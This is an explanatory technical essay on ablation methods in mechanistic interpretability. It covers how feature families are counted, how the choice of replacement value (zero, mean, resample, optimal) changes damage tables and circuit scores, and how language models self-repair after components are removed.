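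An SAE could describe the plane of the circle with two latents, but both would have to be active for most of the days on the circle, and training penalises that. Using many latents that each cover a small arc incurs a lower penalty. To recover the circle, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

They also checked that the models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the representation of Monday to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 small has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. So a family can be clearly visible in a model's activations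 and still not help with the task the experimenter chose.

Ablating the plane of the circle would remove all seven days at once. A damage table with a column for each day would show a perfect common row, even though the experimenter had removed only one feature, listed under seven names. A test of the list family should therefore count the weekday circle as one member and the month circle as another. Whether one computation moves both forward is then still an open question.

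Sometimes two ways of counting features are equally legitimate. If a network sorts pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, we could say that it has two features, redness and cubeness, or four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions account for what it does with these pictures.

In the table with two columns, redness and cubeness, ablating whatever computes redness damages only redness, and ablating whatever computes cubeness damages only cubeness. In the table with four columns, one for each object, either ablation impairs all four. Without redness, for example, the network can't tell a red egg from a blue egg or a red cube from a blue cube. The same two ablations therefore seem to reveal separate mechanisms in the first table and two shared mechanisms in the second.

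Both tables are correct. A conclusion about sharing applies to a particular list of features, which is one more reason to fix the list early. Results on new inputs can still favour one description. Suppose the network also handles red spheres, and removing the redness computation harms its performance on those too. This would favour the two-feature description, which predicts the result, over the four-object description, which doesn't cover red spheres.

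### Heads, neurons, directions or weights

With the columns settled, the experimenter needs something to ablate. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture defines them, so any two laboratories can ablate the same ones. But either can mix unrelated computations, and a single computation can also spread over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the attention weights of a small language model into functional pieces and found that most of the pieces extended across heads. (The size of the component also affects how specific the damage looks.)

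Directions in the residual stream are finer-grained than attention heads. An SAE latent provides a direction and its strength on each token, but it captures only the result of a computation. If ablating a latent for "second in the list" breaks every continuation, later steps must depend on that information, but the experimenter still doesn't know which weights produced it.

Ablating a latent also requires care because an SAE never reproduces an activation **x** exactly. It leaves an error **ε**, the difference between **x** and the reconstruction. If an experimenter encodes **x**, sets latent *i* to zero, and feeds the reconstruction back into the model, this removes the error along with the latent. All the family's scores may then fall, and the experimenter might attribute the drop to the latent when most of it came from the missing error. According to the interactive version of the paper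 by Bushnaq and colleagues, earlier researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents, and the model then performed only as well as it would have with a tenth of its training compute.

The remedy is to subtract only the latent's own contribution, its activity times its direction:

**x**′ = **x** − f_i(**x**) **d**_i

Everything else stays in place, including the error term **ε**. Li ablated latents in this way, and Chanin and colleagues also kept the error term. When f_i is already zero, the formula returns the original activation, so ablating an inactive latent correctly does no damage. The method's weakness is that some of "starts with S" could remain in **ε** after the ablation, and more could remain in the latents that absorbed it. Small damage is therefore weak evidence that the model does not need the feature.

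#### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for the mechanisms in the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c **u**_c **v**_cᵀ

Each piece outputs the direction **u**_c in proportion to how far the input points along **v**_c. The method uses ablation to choose among the endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. A second network estimates the importance *g* of each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers multiply each piece by a number *m* anywhere between *g* and 1, so a piece with importance 1 has to stay whole, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should hardly change under any combination of these multipliers.

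There are too many combinations to try them all. During training, the researchers drew some at random and searched for others adversarially, adjusting the values of *m* step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then changed the pieces and their importances so that even these adversarial ablations caused less error in the output. Other terms in the training objective rewarded using few pieces per token and using each piece on few tokens.

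The combinations matter because the outputs of two pieces may cancel on some input. Removing both pieces then changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would not detect that these two matter. Removing only one changes the output, because the other's output is no longer cancelled. An adversarial search would find that combination, and both pieces would have to count as important.

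The same requirement discourages splitting one general piece into many narrow ones. If the method marked only one of the narrow pieces as important at a time, the ablations would often leave the others on and the output would overshoot. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same.

They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Many had a clear role. For instance, in one attention layer, a piece that responds to forms of "to be" and another that responds to "it" interact to detect phrases such as "it is".

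It is less certain how faithful the pieces are. An adversarial search that changed only pieces the method had marked as unimportant could still severely disrupt the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original model's output, which is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable either, but they do not claim to have settled how much is enough. For a test of sharing, I would treat the pieces as better candidates than heads, but still unconfirmed ones.

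### Predicting damage to members left out of the search

If the experimenter now searches many components for one that matters to both weekdays and months, the search is likely to succeed even if the mechanisms are separate. For example, if each of 10,000 components has an independent 1% chance of badly damaging any given feature, on average about one will damage both weekdays and months by luck (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1). Reporting that component as the shared mechanism would repeat the original mistake, this time by selecting rows instead of columns.

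The *held-out-member design* avoids this by leaving some members of the family out of the search. The experimenter might choose the component using only weekdays and months. Before ablating it on numbers and letters of the alphabet, they would write down which scores should fall, by roughly how much, and which near misses should stay largely intact. In the example above, ablating the lucky component has a 1% chance of also damaging numbers, while ablating a real "add one" step should damage them nearly every time, unless the model has another way to get the answer.

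The procedure can closely follow HiPACE, in which Zhang and colleagues froze their measure before scoring any of the new families. They held out whole families to test a claim about families in general, but a claim about one mechanism needs held-out members of the same family.

Holding out some members of the family is a demanding test when they have little in common with the others except the proposed operation, as with letters and months. Holding out Thursday while searching with the other six days tests almost nothing, because a mechanism that only stored the days of the week would pass. Holding out new prompts about weekdays has the same limitation. Researchers can also hold out each list in turn and repeat the search. If they keep finding the same component, that is further evidence for it.

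The near misses are still necessary because a component that most predictions depend on, like E in the invented table, would also pass the test on the held-out lists.

If numbers survive the ablation, contrary to the prediction, the family may be smaller than the experimenter thought. The revised hypothesis then needs to be tested on new held-out members, such as the seasons or the signs of the zodiac. Families of this kind contain few such lists, so the experimenter can revise the hypothesis only a few times and still have new members to test it on.

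## What should the removed activity be replaced with?

An experimenter who ablates a component has to choose a value to put in its place, since the model has no value that means "this component is missing". The choice matters even more for a feature family than for a single feature, because some replacements restore what the family members have in common.

### Five replacements

Here, h(*x*) is the component's normal output on input *x*, F(*x*) is the model's prediction, and F(*x*; *a*) is the prediction when the experimenter sets the component's output to *a*. The methods differ only in the value of *a*.

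| Method | Value of *a* |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[h(*x*′)], the average output over inputs *x*′ from D |
| Resample ablation | h(*x*′), the output on one input *x*′ drawn from D |
| Counterfactual ablation | h(π(*x*)), the output on an edited copy π(*x*) of the same input |
| Optimal ablation | the constant *a*\* that makes E[L(F(*x*; *a*), F(*x*))] as small as possible |

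D is the *reference distribution*, the set of inputs that supplies the average or the sample. L measures how far the ablated prediction is from the original, for instance as a KL divergence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a prediction. *Deletion* removes the information that h(*x*) carried about the input. *Spoofing* introduces false information. The later layers may treat *x* as a different input, or they may receive signals that contradict one another in a way that never happened during training. The harm from deletion shows what a component contributes, and spoofing inflates the measurement.

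**Zero ablation** deletes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every input. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, setting one to zero is equivalent to removing it from the model, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias. But zero ablation can still spoof a signal. If a head normally writes 5 in some direction and 0 only after an open bracket, setting it to zero gives later layers the signal for an open bracket on every input.

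Zero is a more unusual value for some components than for others. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the values of single entries in the outputs of attention heads, which they call attention neurons. Most of these neurons had values spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so their means were close to zero. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero.

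**Mean ablation** removes what varies across D and keeps what is constant. Because *a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about which input the model is processing. But the average may be a value the component never produces. For example, the mean of the weekday circle is its centre, where no day lies. Pochinkov and colleagues try to avoid this problem with *peak ablation*, which uses a neuron's most common value instead of its average.

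**Resample ablation** uses a real output from another input, so the value is normal, but it usually carries wrong information. If the experimenter takes a head's output from "Thursday, Friday," and inserts it into "Monday, Tuesday,", the model may favour "Saturday". The score for "Wednesday" then falls both because the right information is gone and because wrong information has been added. In tests of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recognises which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation gave 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, while resampling gave 0% because it pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

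Using the mean takes less compute than drawing many resamples, but in a real model the prediction at the average value, F(*x*; E[h(*x*′)]), generally differs from the average prediction over resamples, E[F(*x*; h(*x*′))]. The two would agree if the later layers were linear.

**Counterfactual ablation** keeps the replacement close to the original by editing the prompt as little as possible. The standard test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The counterfactual prompt changes only the names. The component's output then differs only in what depends on the names, and it stays mostly consistent with the rest of the stream. However, someone has to design a suitable edit for each task, and the replacement depends on *x*, so it can contain information that the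 experimenter meant to delete. A variant called *counterfactual mean ablation* prevents this by averaging over the edited prompts of the whole set.

**Optimal ablation**, Li and Janson's own proposal, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant *a* by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones. No method whose replacement is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. They acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since there may be no single value that is a good compromise for all the inputs. The optimal value *a*\* may also be far from a normal activation, and it may activate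 a mechanism that the intact model did not use for the task.

They doubt that normality is the right criterion. One neuron's value can often be calculated almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any internal change produces a combination the model has never seen. The change matters only if the later layers respond to the difference.

### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For each method, they ranked the components by the damage it caused and checked how well the ranking matched the one from counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best earlier method when a good edit exists. They also calculated the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method.

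| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, and mean ablation did three times as much. The correlations are a bigger problem for a damage table than the ratios, because zero ablation's rank correlation of 0.590 means that it also changes which components look important. Multiplying every entry by nine would alone preserve the pattern of rows and columns.

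The methods don't always rank in the same order. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero, but to between 18% and 27% with resampling. In a vision transformer, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so the results probably overstate the harm that resampling would do if the sample matched the prompt.

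Training a model with dropout could in principle make zero a neutral replacement. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so later layers learn that zero carries no information. Li and Janson object that retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Dropout also leads the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes individual components harder to interpret.

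### What the choice means for a family

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. For a feature family it helps to divide the deviation again:

h(*x*) = μ + *c* + *m*(*x*)

Here μ is the head's average output on general text, *c* is what it adds on every prompt of the family, and *m*(*x*) is what it adds for a particular member of the family, such as weekdays or months. Zero ablation removes all three parts. Replacing the output with its mean over general text removes almost all of *c* and *m*, provided the family is rare in that text. The mean over the family's prompts is μ + *c* plus the average of *m*, so replacing the output with that mean keeps *c*. Replacing it with a sample from a sibling list also keeps *c*, but swaps one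 member's *m* for another's.

Suppose a head recognises ordered lists and writes a common signal of strength 4 that means "advance by one", which later layers apply to whichever list is present. It also writes a private signal of strength 1 in a direction reserved for that list. Each list's score is the sum of the common signal and its private signal, so the clean score is 5. The family has three equally frequent lists, which make up 1% of general text, and μ does not affect the scores. The last column is for a second head that writes only the common signal and has a clean score of 4.

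| Replacement | Score left | Damage | Damage for the purely shared head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean over general text | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sample from a sibling list | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Mean over the family | 4.33 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Mean over the same list | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the replacement is a mean over the family, ablating the purely shared head does no measurable damage to any member. Its row in the damage table is all zeros, even though it is the clearest possible case of a shared mechanism. The first head's row reflects only its private part, and is so low and even that an experimenter would probably dismiss it. The table therefore understates sharing in the heads that have the most of it.

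The last row of the example shows an easy mistake. If the experimenter uses a mean over weekday prompts for the weekday column, a mean over month prompts for the month column and so on, each column also keeps its own list's private signal. The test can then show damage only to processing that differs between items of the same list.

Optimal ablation does not solve this problem. If the experimenter optimises *a* over the family, gradient descent can find μ + *c*, since supplying the common signal keeps the predictions close to the original ones. By Li and Janson's theorem, optimal ablation cannot do more damage, measured by L, than replacing the activity with the family mean. Their claim that all the excess damage from other methods is spoofing also depends on this choice of D, because they count only information that distinguishes one input in D from another. A signal that is constant across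 D therefore does not count as information.

Other researchers, who traced circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 9B, deliberately used the same property to keep their circuits small. In their code task, a latent for "this is Python" is active throughout, so replacing its activity with the mean hardly changes anything and the latent drops out of the circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to include that latent and every other one the task constantly depends on. Mean ablation is sensible for someone who wants to know how the model chooses between possible continuations of the code. But in a test of the list family, it would also drop a latent for "this is an ordered list", which may be the shared mechanism.

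#### When the shared output varies

Some shared mechanisms write different values for different inputs. For example, a step that adds one to an item's place in a list writes "third" after "Tuesday" and "fifth" after "April". A mean over the family averages these places together, so the loss shows up in every column. Whether a family mean hides the mechanism therefore depends on what the mechanism writes, which the experimenter rarely knows in advance.

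Resampling from a sibling is more informative here because the experimenter can predict which wrong answer the model should give. Suppose the head writes only the next item's position in the sequence. Replacing its output in "Monday, Tuesday," with its output from "January, February," should do no harm, since both prompts call for the third item. Its output from "March, April," should instead make the model say "Friday", the fifth weekday. If the weekday and month computations were unrelated, we would not expect output from a month prompt to favor Friday in particular. Spoofing is a nuisance when measuring importance, but here it would be evidence for a common code. Feucht and colleagues used similar logic when they copied activity from month questions into plain sums.

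#### A feature whose source depended on the method

A 2026 report by an independent researcher shows how much an ablation result can depend on whether the removed activity is replaced with zero or with its mean. The researcher trained an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and looked for features of *induction*, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The highest-scoring latent was active on the second occurrence of a word or phrase. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut the latent's activity by 57%, and the researcher had half-drafted an account of a circuit in which one head drives one feature. But replacing that output with its mean raised the latent's activity by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

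A different head behaved consistently. Removing it lowered another latent, one for parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30% with both methods.

The author cautions that the experiment covers one model and one layer, and that the effect sizes come from a single run, although retraining the SAE from two more seeds gave broadly similar results. The prompts were synthetic sequences, and the author did not try resample ablation. The mean-ablation result could mean that many heads each contribute a little or that several can substitute for one another, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

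The author attributes the disagreement to the model never having run with a head whose output is exactly zero. This is plausible, but the division into μ, *c* and *m* suggests another possibility. The mean was taken over the same set of prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If the head's output signals on every such prompt that the text repeats, the mean would restore much of that signal. Using a mean over similar prompts without repetition could distinguish between the explanations. If the 57% drop disappeared there too, the author's explanation would be much better supported.

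### How circuit scores change

The choice of replacement has received the most attention in research on circuits. A *circuit* is a set of components, or of connections between them, thought to perform a task. To test a circuit, researchers keep it, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the original logit difference remains.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known example, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The team that discovered it had reported a score of 87%. They used mean ablation, with averages from prompts containing three unrelated names, and ablated whole heads at the token positions the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues varied one choice at a time. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads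 raised it. When these ablations followed the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Scores were also higher when the mean was taken over more prompts. This is probably because an average over a few prompts still resembles those prompts, so it works partly like a resample and pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

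A tiny artificial model shows that this is more than measurement noise. Researchers can compile a simple program into the weights of a transformer, so they know every step it performs. One such model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling puts the same position back, so the circuit can leave this connection out, but zero ablation destroys the position, so the circuit must include it. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model and another like it because they used resampling, while researchers judged them against a circuit defined by zero ablation. All three were perfect when measured against the circuit that resampling requires.

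The choice of replacement matters much more when a test keeps a circuit than when it removes one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both tests on the same set of components. When the researchers removed the components, the results of zero, mean and resample ablation differed by at most seven percentage points. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean and 3% with resample. Zero ablation looked best because it also deleted the components that normally push against the predicted token, not because of the circuit itself.

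At 1,000 connections, the best IOI circuit that Li and Janson found with optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best one found with mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one found with resampling. Optimal ablation also makes the handmade IOI circuit look better by comparison. With the other methods, their search algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the handmade one, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the handmade one had only 29% less loss.

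#### Cases where the method made little difference

These results come mostly from GPT-2 small and from tests that ablate nearly everything. Making a damage table involves ablating much less, and the replacement methods can agree in that case. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated the components behind six tasks in five larger models, replacing their activity first with zeros and then with means over altered prompts of the task being tested. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86.

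They also measured how much further accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own components than when they ablated those of other tasks. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 points with zero and 1.6 with the mean under one method of finding the components, and 5.4 and 6.9 under another. For neurons, it was about 27 to 29 points with zero and 31 to 36 with the mean. The conclusion was the same each time. Their means left each task's constant part in place, so that part seems to have mattered little for these tasks. But they measured only accuracy, and an ablation large enough to bring accuracy close to chance leaves little room for the replacement methods to differ.

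In *Beyond Importance* (2026), mean and zero ablation both ranked the first MLP block as the most important component for fact recall in GPT-2 small, though the size of the effects differed. The choice of replacement mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one alone. It tested how well this ranking identifies the IOI circuit's *backups*, heads that matter mainly after others have been removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A measure that first removes other heads scored at least 0.941 with every replacement, so a better-designed experiment can make the results depend less on the replacement.

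The mean is sometimes uninformative. Park and colleagues compared two groups of five heads in a small reasoning model, one that had become active through further training and one from the original model. Mean-ablating either group lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50. They attribute this to the reference distribution, because open-ended solutions vary so much in length and content that no average represents them well. They used zero ablation for their main results instead, and interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are switched off completely. That caution seems right, because zero ablation may separate two groups more sharply only because setting activity to zero is a larger disruption for one of them.

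### Is there one correct replacement?

Li and Janson think there is a correct replacement, at least for measuring importance. They want to know the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component, which is what optimal ablation measures by definition. Miller and colleagues disagree that the task alone determines the method, because they think the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to produce a name at all, but the mean over IOI prompts is appropriate if the researcher assumes a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one.

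In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that a sufficiently clear question always has one correct ablation. One author agreed for the reader's example, where the question is how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch and the correct ablation is zero. The author also conceded that the contrast between zero and mean ablation was imprecise, because a mean over ordinary web text should include the decision to produce a name just as well as zero does. The choice between averaging and resampling remained open, since resampling favours a particular wrong answer.

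The two sides disagree mainly over whether a constant contribution counts as part of what a component does. For a feature family it can, because a signal shared by the features may be constant across the family. The choice of reference distribution therefore matters more than whether the ablation is labeled "zero" or "mean". Two experimenters who both report mean ablation may have removed entirely different things if they averaged over different inputs.

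### Matching the replacement to the hypothesis

The experimenter should first state what information the component supplies according to the hypothesis. The reference inputs should then either lack that information or vary in it, but otherwise resemble the test prompts as closely as possible.

For a shared "add one" step, this rules out averaging over the family alone. Averaging over general text is safer, but it also removes everything else that distinguishes short lists from ordinary prose, so the damage may have nothing to do with order. Unordered lists, such as "apple, chair,", are a better reference. They keep the commas, length and layout, and the experimenter can average separately at each token position so that the final comma gets a value from other final commas. It helps to check that the suspected signal is weak on these lists, because if a head still writes "advance by one" after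 "chair", the average will put the signal back.

Testing for processing specific to one list requires the opposite replacement, which keeps the place and changes the list. For example, activity from "January, February," can replace activity from "Monday, Tuesday,". If this makes the model's predictions worse, that is evidence of processing the two lists do not share. A sample from a different place in the other list tests whether both lists use a common code for place. If they do, the model should predict the weekday that matches the new place, such as "Friday" instead of "Wednesday".

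Every column of the damage table and every matched control should use the same kind of reference. The experiment's report should state which reference inputs were used, how many there were, and whether the average was taken separately at each position. It should also give results for at least one reference outside the family and one inside it, with zero or optimal ablation as a further check.

Disagreements between these results are often informative. If replacing a component's activity with the outside reference damages the whole family, but replacing it with the family mean damages hardly any of it, the component probably writes the same signal for every member. If both replacements cause damage, its output varies within the family, and the sibling swaps can help show whether the members use the same code. If only replacing the activity with zero causes damage, the family may depend on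 something the component writes on all text, or the model may be reacting to an abnormal value. Neither would be evidence of a mechanism specific to the family.

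## Why can a model survive the loss of the part that did the work?

Ablating the component that produced an answer sometimes hardly changes the answer, because later components change their outputs and make up for part of the loss. This *self-repair* is a problem for a damage table, because each entry shows only the loss that remains after the repair. Most of the evidence about self-repair comes from single tasks, so researchers who test a feature family have to infer its effects from those results.

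### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case came from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a sentence that has named Mary twice and John once should end with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. Others bring this information to the last position, where it keeps the final heads, the *name movers*, from attending to "Mary". The name movers attend to "John" instead and copy it to the output.

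Three name movers do most of the copying. The researchers ablated all three at once to check that they had not missed any, expecting the model to fail at the task. The logit difference between the two names, normally 3.56, fell by only 5%.

They then searched again for heads that directly affected the output and selected the eight most influential as *backup name movers*. These heads contributed little to the right answer in the intact model, but more after the ablation. Four of them behaved much like the regular name movers, while the others copied both names or favoured the repeated one. The circuit also contains two *negative name movers*, which normally lower the score of the right name. After the ablation, one lowered it less and the other raised it.

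Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, because it rewards models that can do without any one part. They added that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at one narrow task.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

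The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in the answer's logit when only the ablated layer's own term in the final sum changes, and every other layer keeps its original output. The *total effect* is the change when later layers respond to the ablation as they normally would. If the normalisation before the final step stays fixed, the two are related by

total effect = direct effect + changes in the direct effects of all later layers

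McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use.

To locate the cause, they measured each layer's direct effect before and after replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

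The late MLP layers changed in a different way. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the most likely token, an effect the team called *erasure*. When an ablation removed the attention layer that had raised this logit, the MLP layers lowered it less.

A toy model shows why an ablation alone cannot tell these two responses apart. Suppose one component writes *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, a later component writes *f*, and the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. If *f* = −*x*, the later component erases *x*, so *y* is always 0. If instead *f* is 0 while *x* is intact and *u* when *x* is missing, the later component acts as a backup, so *y* is always *u*. Setting *x* to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

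In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation across prompts, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs erasing less.

The researchers trained this model without any form of dropout, and they say that this disproves the earlier guess. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small. The researchers conjecture that training steps occasionally break parts of a network, which gives an advantage to models that tolerate such failures.

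### A head that stops suppressing

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small does. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely, which raises the probability of "war".

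In the IOI task, the head lowers the correct name's logit because the name movers have just predicted that name and it already appears in the prompt. Without the name movers, the head has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. The backup name movers contributed to the rest through what the team describes as a qualitatively different mechanism.

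### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI and factual recall are narrow tasks, so self-repair might have been peculiar to them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in several model families, using samples of ordinary training text. They replaced the output of single heads with output from unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

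If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair more than made up for the loss, so the prediction improved.

#### Repair by normalisation

Part of the repair involved no backup at all. Before a model turns its residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. The divisor then falls to *S*′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If the ablated head affects only the final stream, the change in the right token's logit is

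Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

A ratio *S*/*S*′ of just 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10. Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore cause some of the repair that the experimenter measures.

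Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they warn against taking the figure literally. They used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these steps, the averages were too extreme to interpret.

#### Anti-erasure neurons

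Rushing and Nanda also traced the reduced erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. When the experimenter ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. They call this *anti-erasure*.

After a head was ablated, a few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the repair, while many others made small changes that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that mattered most differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

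Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. They offered a speculative account of why it might be common, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer treats the current state of the residual stream as a guess at the next token and reduces the remaining error. On this account, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

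Some evidence fits this hypothesis. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, without any ablation. They started copying names in the IOI task too when the researchers gave them the version of the stream that the regular name movers read. But Rushing and Nanda had the impression that heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, did not undergo self-repair, so the hypothesis may apply to only some of a model's work.

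### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree that the causes are so varied. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the ablated one in the intact model. Removing a component entirely gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that responds in proportion to its input, so they varied the signal gradually.

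Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". The score was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which the team called the *core*, carried 53% to 57% of the effect.

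#### The dose axis

Let *a*(*x*) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and *a*(*x*′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a*(*x*) + *a*(*x*′))/2 and their difference is Δ = *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*). If an experimenter sets the neuron to any value *v*, the dose is

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that for the true statement *m* = 4 and Δ = −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, and the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, the full signal for the wrong verdict. Zero ablation, which is meant to delete the neuron's information, gives a dose of −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces.

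Other kinds of ablation also produce doses that the experimenter did not choose. Mean ablation over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for individual pairs with a small Δ. Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to give a dose of +1 or −1. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair may therefore have come from varying doses.

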